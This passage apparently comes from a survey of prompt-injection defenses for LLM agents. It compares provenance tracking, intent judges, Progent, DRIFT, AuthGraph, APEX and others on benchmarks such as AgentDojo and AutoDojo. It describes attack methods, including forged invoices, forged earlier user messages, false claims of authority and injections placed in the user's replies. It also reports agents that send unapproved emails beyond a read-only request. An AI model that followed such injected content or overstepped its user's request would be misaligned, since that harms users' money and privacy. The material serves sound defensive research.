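This works because the user has already chosen the action, and the planner needs only that one bit to decide whether to take it. For more open requests, Costa and colleagues suggest having the quarantined model choose from a list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. The planner has to write that list without knowing the email's contents and with little guidance from (c). Including a bank transfer would let anyone who can write the email trigger one, but leaving it out would prevent the honest plumber from being paid.

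### The invoice, honest and forged

This table compares how the two defenses handle the 240-euro payment to the plumber. In the forged file or email, the attacker has replaced account B with account C and added no commands. The intent judge can read the file and interprets the request in its ordinary sense. Strict provenance tracking requires the choice of tool, the payee and the amount all to be trusted. It uses a fixed plan so that opening a file doesn't taint everything else.

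| Request | File or email | Proposed payee | Intent comparison | Strict provenance tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Pay 240 euros to B | Honest | B | Allows | Allows |
| (a) Pay 240 euros to B | Forged | C | Blocks, since the user named B | Blocks, since C came from the file |
| (b) Pay the invoice | Honest | B | Allows | Blocks, since B came from the file |
| (b) Pay the invoice | Forged | C | Allows | Blocks, since C came from the file |
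| (c) Deal with the email | Honest | B | Allows | Blocks, since the email chose the action and the payee |
| (c) Deal with the email | Forged | C | Allows | Blocks, for the same reason |

Both defenses get (a) right. Under (b) and (c), neither can distinguish the honest payment from the forged one.

Intent comparison does worse on (c) than on (b), although the table makes them look equally bad, because under (c) the attacker can ask for more than a payment. Suppose the forged email also requests the user's last three bank statements. Under (b), a judge has a clear reason to refuse, since the user asked only for a payment. Under (c), the user asked the agent to deal with what the email asks, which includes sending the statements. Task Shield, the step-by-step judge from Jia and colleagues, tests whether an instruction helps achieve one of the user's tasks, and here every instruction in the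 email does. Their to-do list example has the same problem, because if the user wants everything on the list done, an item that an attacker added contributes as much as paying the electricity bill.

The judge can still provide limited protection by stopping an action that the email never requested or one that came from another document. It may also flag a plumber's request for bank statements as suspicious, but only by relying on general knowledge about plumbers, because the user's request doesn't rule out sending them.

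Strict provenance tracking blocks the bank statements and every other forged request under (c), but it also blocks the honest plumber's requests. Ma and colleagues found a similar effect in two defenses that derive a policy or plan from the user's request. Attacks on action-open tasks rarely succeeded, partly because the defenses often allowed only read-only tools.

Can a defense follow the useful text and ignore the rest? Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, tested this with 89 tasks for agents that work in a computer terminal. They removed a necessary detail from each request and put it in something the agent would come across, such as a code comment or an error message. Next to this cue they placed a distractor, an instruction for an unrelated chore. An agent's score is

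T = U · R,

where U is how often it completes the task after seeing the cue (counting only tasks it can do with the full request), and R is how often it ignores a distractor it has seen. GPT-5.5 had the highest U, at 85%, but an R of only 27%, for a score of 23%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 72%, with 77% and 94%.

Adding a defense usually reduced one failure but increased the other. On GPT-5.4 mini, a defense called SIC, which rewrites untrusted text to remove instructions, cut the share of runs with an executed distractor from 65% to 3%. It also cut task completion from 36% to 1%, because it removed the cues as well. Task Shield did much better on the same model, with distractors executed in 7% of runs and a task completion rate of 33%, but this didn't carry over to the two other models tested. So comparing text with the request can sometimes separate a cue from a distractor. However, these distractors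 were harmless and unrelated to the user's goal, while an attacker would choose something that fits in. When the team made distractors match the task more closely, one model's R fell from 88% to 50%.

### Prompt injection as a breach of context

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that separating instructions from data is the wrong goal for requests that leave the decision to untrusted content. In one of their examples, an email asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The right response depends on whether the approval is real, and a defense that ignores everything in the email will ignore genuine approvals too.

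They turn instead to contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by Helen Nissenbaum. It judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. A patient's diagnosis may go to a doctor, for example, but not from the doctor to the patient's employer. Each norm has five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend from disclosures to any action an agent might take:

| Parameter | What the agent must establish | The plumber's payment under (c) |
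|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request | The plumber, according to the email |
| Receiver | Who gets the result | Whoever owns the account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake | The user, whose money it is |
| Information type | What action or data the sender wants | A transfer of 240 euros |
| Transmission principle | On what authority the agent would act | The user's instruction to deal with the email |

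An attacker can exploit this in three ways. The first is to misrepresent the flow by giving a false value for a parameter, such as claiming that account C is the plumber's or that the user has already approved the payment. The second is to manipulate the norms, for instance by arguing that the user will suffer if the agent delays. The third is to mix flows by putting an authorised request and an unauthorised one in the same message, so that permission for the first seems to cover the second.

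#### What the experiments found

To test false claims of authority, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails. In each pair, one email included a claim that the user's assistant already had permission to act, and the other had a neutral clause in its place. Two versions of the Prompt Guard classifier performed close to chance at telling them apart, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59.

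The same emails then went to an email assistant whose user had asked only for a summary. Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply anyway in 54.0% of cases with the false claim and 49.8% without it. MetaSecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist injections, did so in 88.2% and 85.1% of cases, respectively. The false claim raised these rates by only three or four percentage points, so the results mostly show that both models were bad at respecting a read-only request.

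Attacks succeeded far more often when the attacker could revise the emails. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the attacker, had three series of up to 15 attempts at each of 150 scenarios against an assistant running the same model. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user, which the assistant took as the user's instruction. The best emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 (63.3%), GPT-5.2 (89.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro (92.6%). The setup favoured the attacker, who could read the assistant's system prompt. That prompt also told the assistant to send emails whenever it judged this appropriate, without checking with the user.

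The evidence on manipulating norms is weaker. Attacks that were supposed to use only arguments about the user's interests rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2, but the attacking model's output often broke this rule by including claims that the user had consented. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat this result as qualitative.

Agents sometimes sent unapproved messages even without an attacker. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined an internal request the agent was allowed to handle with a request to send an outside contact a message that nobody had approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message 6% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2.

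### Why some errors are unavoidable

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed rule can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions. If a claim would justify an action when true, an attacker can make the same claim falsely, so a fixed rule can block the attacker only by also rejecting people who make the claim honestly.

Their formal version considers two states of the world. In w⁺ the action is appropriate, and in w⁻ an attacker has arranged things so that it isn't, but the agent observes exactly the same thing, o, in both. Under (b), for example, the invoice could name account C in both states, with C belonging to the plumber in w⁺ and to the attacker in w⁻. Let p be the probability that the agent acts after observing o. Since it can't tell the states apart, p is the same in both, so

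P(acts in w⁻) + P(refuses in w⁺) = p + (1 − p) = 1.

Therefore, at least one of the two errors has a probability of at least one half. For a rule that always gives the same answer, one of the errors is certain.

The proof covers every defense described so far, including model judges, label checks and causal tests. In the proof, o includes everything the agent knows, including its memory and the results of any verification. Strict provenance tracking satisfies the equation by not paying C in either state. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the guarantees of FIDES, which cover stopping certain attacks but not paying every honest plumber.

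Nor does it make all rules equally good. Suppose a wrong payment costs the user 240 euros and a delayed honest one costs 5 euros in trouble. If q is the share of such invoices that are forged, paying is better on average only when

240q < 5(1 − q),

or when q is below about 2%. For a calendar event that the user can delete, the agent could afford to accept far more forgeries.

The theorem's proof also covers only cases where two indistinguishable states exist, although Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian write in their abstract that an attacker can always construct a context in which a blocked flow looks legitimate. They acknowledge the limit in an appendix, where they write that a trusted verifier would remove the ambiguity. How much the argument matters in practice depends on how often an agent can obtain evidence that the attacker can't fake.

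### Evidence the attacker can't fake

Provenance labels are such evidence. The forged messages worked because the assistant had to judge from the text whether the user had written them. Software that labels the whole email as untrusted would also label any quotation inside it as untrusted, however convincing it looks. None of the experiments tested a defense of this kind, so the 96.7% is weak evidence about provenance tracking. The policy for consequential actions would have blocked those replies. The more permissive policy that Costa and colleagues used for email on AgentDojo might have allowed some, because it accepts a message if its recipients are already allowed to read everything in it. Such a reply wouldn't leak a secret, but it could still commit the user to something.

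Authenticating the sender goes further. Costa and colleagues suggest that if a user asks for a password reset link, the planner could accept only links from trusted addresses, perhaps inferring the right domain from the request. In one AgentDojo task, FIDES failed to return the correct link because it couldn't distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. If the plumber signs invoices with a key that the user already trusts, an attacker without the key can't swap B for C unnoticed, which makes (b) much safer.

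Under (c), authentication establishes who is asking but not what they may ask for. A genuine plumber could still ask for bank statements, and the colleague in the mixed-flow experiment was who they appeared to be. Sometimes the agent also has no independent source to consult. Seip and colleagues give the example of finding a software repository that provides some function, where the agent can check that it does only by looking at the repository itself.

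### Asking the user

The user is another source of evidence, but under (b) and (c) they may have only the forged document to check the account number against.

People also approve things they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved each action individually. Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

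The rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than individual approval. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. Since 140 rules means 35 people, who faced 245 unwanted actions in total, about 60% got through. This implies that individual approval let through roughly 40%. No attacker was trying to make the requests look reasonable, and the participants had no money of their own at stake, so the rates could differ in real use.

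According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the agent developers Perplexity and Anthropic both identify a related problem, approval fatigue, as a core vulnerability of asking users to confirm each action.

Attackers can also inject instructions through the user's reply to an agent's question. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) removed one necessary detail from AgentDojo requests so that the agent had to ask for it, then placed the attacker's text in the reply. The attack succeeded 34.0% of the time against OpenAI's o3 and 35.7% against Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 1.8% and 2.2% when the request was complete and the attack arrived in ordinary tool results. The attacker must be able to write into the reply, for instance because it passes through a shared system. Even if only the user can answer, they could deliver the injection by accident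 if they paste in a paragraph from the plumber's email.

### Narrowing the task

Users can also reduce the problem by leaving fewer decisions open. In the mixed-flow experiment, adding a sentence that required the user's approval for external communication reduced violations from 65% to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models. Examples of what the user normally delegates also helped. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests that went beyond its instructions when it had no history, and 7.0% after seeing one to ten legitimate requests. Gemini 3 Pro improved only from 32.2% to 24.2%. An attacker who could shape the early requests could also use the history to make later ones look normal.

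A limit such as "deal with the plumber's email, but don't send any documents" gives an intent judge something to compare the agent's actions with, and ordinary software can enforce it by withholding the relevant tools. This protects the bank statements but not the payment. If the user permits transfers to whichever account the email names, B and C are both still within the limit. To exclude C, the user would have to turn (c) into (a) by reading the email and finding the plumber's real account number, which is most of the work they wanted the agent to do.

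## Combining the user's authorisation with the origin of each value

An attacker can try to redirect a payment without altering the invoice. Suppose a plumber's genuine invoice names account B, but a stranger emails to say that the plumber now uses account C. The user says "Pay the plumber's invoice", and the agent reads both the invoice and the email. An intent judge may accept a payment to C, while a strict provenance rule would block payment to either account.

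A combined rule could allow B and refuse C. It would permit the transfer the user asked for and let the payee come from the invoice but from no other document. To apply such a rule, a system has to work out from the request which sources may supply which values, then check each call against the result. In several systems, a language model writes the rules from the request before the agent opens anything untrusted. Some of these systems have rules only about tools and values, while others also cover where the values come from.

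### Turning the request into a policy

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is of the simpler kind. A model turns the user's request into a policy, a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a named tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. For "Pay 240 euros to account B", the policy could allow only a transfer of that amount to that account. Ordinary software checks every call, applies the "forbid" rules first, and blocks anything that no rule allows.

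A policy written before the run can't include details that only the data reveals, so Progent can update it:

1. A model sees the request, the available tools and the latest tool call, but not its result. It decides whether the policy might need to change.
2. If so, a model that does see the result proposes a new policy.
3. An SMT solver, a program that can prove statements about logical formulas, compares the new policy with the old one.

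Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement. The set of permitted calls can't grow without approval, even if an injection has fooled the model that proposes the updates.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. That test imitated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion, so the guarantee contributed nothing to the 1.0%, which depended on the policies the model wrote. The initial policy alone, with no updates, gave 2.5%. Automatically rejecting expansions worked better than approving them, and having a person review the initial policy and every expansion reduced attack success to 0%. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the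 reviewer would have fairly little to read.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent still depends on a model to filter malicious instructions out of tool results. The objection is fair when approval is automatic, but with a careful approver, the solver limits what the model can do if it is fooled.

Narrowing a policy can cause trouble too. In Progent's example, the agent looks up the user's Slack handle, and the policy then narrows to allow messages only to that handle. In the plumber example, the initial policy might allow a transfer to any payee, because the request doesn't name one. If the model then relied on the stranger's email, it could narrow the rule to account C. The solver would accept this because the new policy allows fewer calls, and Progent would block the legitimate payment. Its rules check tool names and argument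 values, so they can't require a payee to come from the invoice.

### Letting the plan change

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a plan instead. Before the agent reads anything, a planner model lists the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete the request, with a checklist for each call's arguments. The checklist can record that an argument depends on an earlier call, so it partly covers where values come from.

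When the agent departs from the plan, DRIFT uses a model to classify the unexpected tool as one that reads, writes or executes, where executing means interacting with a third party. DRIFT allows reads. For writes and executions, a model checks whether the changed sequence still serves the user's request. If it does, DRIFT adds the call to the plan. Otherwise, it asks the user. Another model checks each tool result for instructions that conflict with the request, and ordinary code masks them before the result enters the agent's memory.

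Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini:

| Version | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 63.55% | 48.27% | 30.67% |
| Fixed plan | 43.22% | 36.17% | 2.14% |
| Plan that can change | 58.48% | 45.82% | 5.41% |
| Plan that can change, with masking | 57.29% | 50.93% | 1.35% |

Allowing changes to the plan recovered most of the utility that the fixed plan had lost, but let more attacks through. Masking reduced the number of successful attacks by more than the changes had increased it.

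Approving reads automatically is a weak point because a web request can also leak data. DRIFT would catch such a leak only if its model classified the tool as one that interacts with a third party.

A separate test used six AgentDojo tasks in which outside content specifies the actual task, as in wording (c), "Deal with whatever the plumber's email asks". For example, one task is to carry out the actions in an email titled "TODOs for the week". The undefended agent completed 25.7% of these tasks, DRIFT completed 17.8%, and CaMeL, which fixes its plan before reading the data, completed none. DRIFT therefore kept about 70% of the undefended agent's completion rate on tasks that a fixed plan can't handle.

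Li and colleagues report only completion rates for these six tasks, so their results don't show what happens when an attacker adds an item to the email. Both of DRIFT's later checks make comparisons with the user's request, and an added item arguably doesn't conflict with a request to do what the email says.

DRIFT's models answer fairly simple questions, such as whether a tool only reads data, while Progent's model has to write a complete policy. Li and colleagues think this explains why DRIFT held up better than Progent when they replaced GPT-4o with the weaker GPT-4o-mini.

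### Naming the permitted source of each argument

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, put sources directly into the plan. In their system, AuthGraph, a planner model sees only the request and the list of tools. It writes the expected sequence of calls and gives each security-critical argument one of four permitted origins:

- the user's request
- a tool result, copied word for word
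- a tool result, after some reasoning such as a calculation or summary
- anywhere

For the two kinds of tool result, the plan also lists the tools that may supply the value. In the paper's example, a user wants to book a flight and a hotel, and a planted hotel listing contains an instruction to use a fake flight code. A check on tool names alone would allow the booking, because the user asked for a flight. But the plan requires flight codes to come from the flight search, and the fake code appears only in the hotel results.

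The stranger's email about account C has the same structure. If the plan requires the payee to come from the tool that opens files, an account number from an email fails the check. This protection depends on the two documents arriving through different tools. If the invoice had also come by email, the same tool would have returned both account numbers, and the check would have accepted either.

The plan is one of the two graphs that AuthGraph compares. Another model builds the second from the complete record of the run, including any injected text. Wang and colleagues accept that an injection may mislead this model, and they treat differences between the graphs as signs of an attack. But the comparison uses only the second graph's sequence of tool calls, which an ordinary log would also contain, and ignores its links between evidence and decisions. AuthGraph gets its evidence about each value's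 origin by searching the original tool results.

The comparison has three layers:

1. If the agent has finished the plan and calls a tool that the plan never authorised, code blocks the call.
2. If an unexpected call comes earlier, a model judges whether it is a reasonable extra step, a sign that the agent skipped a step, or suspicious.
3. For values that should appear word for word, code searches the permitted tool results. If it doesn't find the value, a model decides. The model also handles values that need interpretation.

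The published prompt for the model in layer 3 looks too lenient. The model may reject a value only if it can quote an injected instruction to use that value, and it sees only the results of the permitted tools. In the flight example, the instruction is in the hotel listing, which the model doesn't see. Read literally, the prompt would make the model approve the fake code, although the paper presents this as an attack that AuthGraph catches.

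On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced attack success from 40% to 1%, while utility without an attack fell only from 79% to 76%. Without the check on argument sources, attack success was 18%, so this check stopped many attacks that the other layers missed. Removing the model's judgement of unexpected tools raised attack success to 21%. AuthGraph used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent and took nearly twice as long.

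On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, attack success fell from 39% to 2% and utility from 53% to 51%. AuthGraph keeps its utility there by letting the planner mark steps after which it may replan. At such a step, the planner reads the actual tool result and writes the rest of the plan. Code then checks that the new plan uses only tools from a list fixed in advance. An injection in that result can therefore influence the new plan but can't add a tool to the list.

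These figures leave out cases where the user tells the agent to take a value from a source that the attacker has altered. For example, a user asks the agent to invite Alice to a code repository using the address in a file, and the attacker has put a different address there. Wang and colleagues argue that the user chose to trust the file, so the agent hasn't exceeded its authority. About 40% of AgentDyn tasks involve this kind of trust, but the exclusion removed only two successful attacks from the 60 samples they examined. Their definition of authority is defensible, but it would also exclude a forged invoice under wording (b), and the user would still lose the 240 euros.

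### Recomputing a value from its permitted source

*APEX* describes a more precise contract. A clause can name a tool and also restrict which call to that tool counts, for example only the call that opens the plumber's invoice. Other clauses state how to derive one value from another and which actions may use the result.

When the agent proposes a transfer, APEX works backwards from the payee to the clause that should have produced it, then reconstructs the value from the recorded tool results. Scripts list the values that each clause permits. A model may have to choose among them, for instance when the invoice contains several numbers, but it can't introduce a value from elsewhere. The stranger's email therefore couldn't supply account C, even if the same tool had returned that email. If C were on the invoice, the model might choose it.

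With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AgentDojo, APEX completed 80.29% of user tasks under attack, and no attacks succeeded. DRIFT completed 61.05%, with an attack success rate of 1.91%, and CaMeL completed 74.88%, with a rate of 1.11%.

APEX never changes the contract during a run, so untrusted text can't widen it. For the same reason, however, the contract can't fully express a request such as carrying out the to-do items in an email. DRIFT and AuthGraph can attempt such requests because they let a model revise the plan after the agent has read untrusted content.

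### Learning the rule from outcomes

The rule from Yan and colleagues, under which only trusted observations may authorise an action's operation and target, already combines the two questions. But PROVISO, their system, doesn't enforce it. It learns from examples which of two candidate actions is likely to turn out better:

1. A fixed text encoder converts the trusted text, the external text and the two candidates into vectors. Each vector gets a tag for its role.
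2. A small neural network with 17.4 million parameters retrieves relevant vectors, compares them, and then retrieves again in light of the comparison.
3. The network estimates a value for each candidate. PROVISO chooses the higher one, after an adjustment that sets the balance between safety and usefulness.

When refusal is the only alternative in a task, it is the second candidate. The training data records whether each outcome was safe and useful. The network is not guaranteed to follow the rule in cases unlike those in its training data.

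In one controlled experiment close to the plumber's problem, the user authorises an invoice and PROVISO has to choose between two transfers. In a quarter of the cases, the files the agent reads conflict with the invoice. Over 4,096 cases, PROVISO made the correct transfer 88.48% of the time and an unsafe one in fewer than 0.4% of cases. Without the second retrieval, the rate of correct transfers fell to 78.54%, and the drop was larger when the sources conflicted. This suggests the network had learned to compare the user's instruction with the files.

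The AgentDojo test is much less informative about provenance. There, PROVISO chooses between two complete runs of the task. One comes from an agent whose prompt marks external text, a method called BIPIA, and the other from DRIFT. The external text isn't labelled separately, because it enters the network as part of the run that produced it. All the methods in this table use the same benchmark cases:

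| Method | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROVISO | 87.63% | 85.41% | 0.28% |
| BIPIA | 84.54% | 81.28% | 0.20% |
| DRIFT | 84.54% | 81.04% | 0.32% |
| SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 88.66% | 83.35% | 3.46% |

The two methods that supply PROVISO's candidates already stopped nearly every attack, so PROVISO improved on them by completing more tasks. It completed 2,147 of 2,516 attacked runs without a successful attack. Always choosing the first candidate would have completed 2,066, and always choosing the second would have completed 2,034.

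It is also unclear how much the role tags matter. On a benchmark for detecting malicious add-ons, removing the tags lowered the F1 score by only 0.49 points, which could be chance.

Yan and colleagues didn't test attacks adapted to PROVISO. The version that compares complete runs also needs an environment where the agent can safely carry out both runs before one takes effect. A simulated bank allows this, but a real one usually won't let an agent try two payments and then choose which to keep.

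### Requiring evidence for each part of a call

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents ProvenanceGuard, a structured intent check that requires evidence for each part of a proposed call. It uses provenance to catch the agent's own mistakes, such as sending Daniel 30 dollars when the user wanted to request 30 dollars from him, and does not target attacks.

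Ordinary software first confirms that the tool exists and skips the check if the tool can't change anything. A model then works through three stages and stops the call at the first failure:

1. **Tool.** The tool's documented function must suit the step that the agent is working on.
2. **Parameters.** Each value that should come from the context must follow from the request or an earlier result. For example, 1,700 dollars passes if the context mentions two months' rent at 850 dollars each. Text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, doesn't need a source.
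3. **Interpretation.** No other action may have equally good support. The model looks for alternatives without seeing the proposed call, so that it doesn't simply find reasons for the agent's choice.

She and colleagues compared this with a model that judges the call in a single step, and with a single prompt containing the same evidence criteria. These are averages over 11 models:

| Measure | Single judge | Criteria in one prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
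|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Aligned runs stopped, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs stopped, WorkBench | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The large drop to 2.1% was measured on Agent-SafetyBench cases in which agents act without necessary information, which is the error the third stage checks for. WorkBench has a broader mix of errors. There, the criteria account for most of the improvement in detection, while the separate stages mainly reduce unnecessary interruptions. The 14.5% is uncertain because it comes from only 34 aligned runs.

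An attacker could exploit two gaps in the check. It accepts a stranger's email as evidence just as it accepts the user's own words, so the claim about account C would support a payment to C. The first stage also takes the current step from the agent's own plan, so a hijacked agent could describe the attacker's transfer as that step.

The third stage could still help. If the agent has read both the genuine invoice and the email about account C, two payments have some support, and ProvenanceGuard should stop and ask the user. It should also stop under wording (c), since She and colleagues give the example of a user who tells the agent to "handle" a payment request without saying how. But if the attacker has replaced B with C on the only invoice, the payment to C may be the only one with any support.

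### Which parts rest on a model

All six systems use a model somewhere, but they give it different amounts of control over the final decision:

| System | What ordinary software does | What a model does |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Checks calls against the policy and detects expansions | Writes the policy and its updates |
| DRIFT | Masks the instructions that a model has flagged | Writes the plan, classifies unexpected tools, judges changes and finds injections |
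| AuthGraph | Blocks unauthorised tools after the plan ends, searches for values and limits the tools in new plans | Writes the plan, and judges unexpected tools and any values the search can't settle |
| APEX | Lists the permitted values, applies fixed operations and looks for planted tokens | Writes the contract and interprets which permitted value fits |
| PROVISO | Applies the adjustment and picks the higher score | Scores both candidates |
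| ProvenanceGuard | Confirms that the tool exists and skips harmless tools | Judges the tool, its arguments and the interpretation |

In Progent, AuthGraph and APEX, the model writes the initial rules from trusted text, so an injection can't influence them. The rules can still be wrong, and a deterministic check enforces them as written. For example, if AuthGraph's planner omits the source for the payee, the checker skips that argument without warning.

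### Combinations in products

Chrome combines the two approaches more coarsely, pairing the User Alignment Critic, the intent check that Parker describes, with limits on the origins (roughly, the websites) that the agent may use. These limits can keep an unrelated site out of the task, but they apply to whole sites rather than single values. If the user reads email in the browser, the plumber's message and the stranger's come from the same origin.

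The FIDES labels in Microsoft's Agent Framework cover provenance but not what the user asked for. To combine the two, a developer would have to add an intent check or write a policy for each task specifying which untrusted values the request allows.

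## What benchmarks show under fixed and adaptive attacks

Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy that a model writes from the user's request, greatly reduced attack success in one study but barely reduced it in another. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, its developers found that it cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) ran it on 90 new cases with five other models, and attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time, compared with 17.0% with no defense. Both results can be right because AgentDojo's attacks mostly try to make the agent do something extra, while those of Zhang and colleagues change a detail of an action the user had asked for.

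### Why the published scores don't form a ranking

Scores can differ even when the benchmark and the model are the same. *APEX* reports that CaMeL with DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 74.88% of user tasks under attack on AgentDojo, while Ma and colleagues report 35.0% or 44.2%, depending on the attack. Ma and colleagues left out the office suite because its long documents often led agents to complete neither the user's task nor the attacker's. The two teams may also have set CaMeL up differently.

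Benchmark results also depend on how well the model resists attacks without a defense. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so almost any defense would look nearly perfect on that model. Some systems also depend on rules or labels written for the benchmark, and a new user would have to write their own.

This table gives one result for each of the main systems, along with the test conditions. In each pair of figures, the first is the result without the defense and the second is the result with it.

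| System | What it checks | Source and agent model | Test | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | Intent, at each step | Jia and colleagues, GPT-4o | 629 AgentDojo pairs, fixed attack | 47.7%, 2.1% | 50.1%, 69.8% (under attack) |
| RETA | Intent, by the trained agent itself | He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 40 AgentDojo cases, six adaptive attacks | 32.1%, 2.9% | 57.5%, 55.8% (under attack) |
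| MELON | Influence, by a second run | Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o | AgentDojo, four fixed attacks | 16.1%, 0.2% | 80.4%, 68.0% (no attack) |
| FIDES | Labels | Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o | AgentDojo, fixed attack, labels based on its injection tasks | 152 successes, 0 successes | 84.3%, 50.0% (no attack, average of four suites) |
| CaMeL | Fixed plan and origins of values | Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 389 AgentDojo pairs, adaptive attack, developers' policies | 52.4%, 0.0% | 66.7%, 26.3% (no attack) |
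| Progent | Tools and values, by a policy | Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | The same pairs, policies by GPT-4o | 52.4%, 7.7% | 66.7%, 63.2% (no attack) |
| DRIFT | Plan, intent and injected text | Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | The same pairs, plans by GPT-4o | 52.4%, 6.4% | 66.7%, 49.1% (no attack) |

Only the CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT rows are directly comparable. Task Shield's lower attack success rate (2.1%, versus 7.7% for Progent) isn't evidence that it is safer, because nobody refined the attacks to get past Task Shield.

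### AutoDojo: refining attacks from success alone

Good results against fixed attacks have been misleading before. Narisetty and colleagues recount that Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defenses, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time with adaptive attacks. Those defenses relied on prompting, training or filtering, so the result doesn't carry over directly to systems that restrict actions.

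AutoDojo, the benchmark from Ma and colleagues, tests both kinds. The attacker picks a place to write, such as a hotel review, and a goal. It starts with injections from existing attacks, then repeats this loop six times:

1. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, looks at the five most successful injections so far and guesses what kind of defense is running.
2. It writes one new injection.
3. The defended agent runs on several user tasks that involve reading that place. The injection's score is the number of runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

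The attacker sees only this score. The same injection has to work for different users, because an attacker who plants it in a hotel review can't know whose agent will read it.

The study covers ten defenses, five agent models and six task suites, three from AgentDojo and three from AgentDyn. It tested only two of the models on AgentDyn. The table shows the AgentDojo results for GPT-4o-mini. The last three columns break down AutoDojo's attack success by how much the user's request specifies, as in wordings (a), (b) and (c) of the plumber example.

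| Defense | Utility, no attack | Standard attack | AutoDojo, all 389 cases | Fully specified (127) | Parameters open (238) | Action open (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| Reminder | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% | 23.6% | 47.1% | 62.5% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% | 33.1% | 51.7% | 70.8% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 30.7% | 56.7% | 75.0% |
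| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |

Reminder and spotlighting only change the prompt, while PromptGuard, PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter remove suspicious text from tool results. PIGuard, a classifier, stopped every standard attack but let through 28.0% of AutoDojo's attacks, because an injection written as ordinary data contains no sentence that looks like a command. The filters did worst when the user had not specified what action to take, although those 24 cases come from only four user tasks.

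The four defenses that restrict actions resisted attacks much better. Adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones against Progent, CaMeL or ROPE, but successful attacks on DRIFT rose from 10 cases to 25. Ma and colleagues point out that part of DRIFT works like a filter, because it relies on a language model to spot injected instructions. Intent judges that read untrusted text may have the same weakness.

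ROPE tracks the origin of each sensitive argument and blocks the call if the value came from untrusted content instead of the user. Progent's rules check values but not where they came from, so the two can be compared fairly directly. In the banking suite, Progent and DRIFT each let through 15 of 144 attacks, while ROPE and CaMeL let through none. ROPE still completed 8 of the 16 banking tasks, compared with 9 for the undefended agent. That loss is surprisingly small, since 11 of the 16 tasks need details from outside content. Perhaps many need only an amount or a date, which ROPE may not treat as sensitive. In the Slack suite, ROPE let through 12 of 105 attacks, slightly more than Progent's 9.

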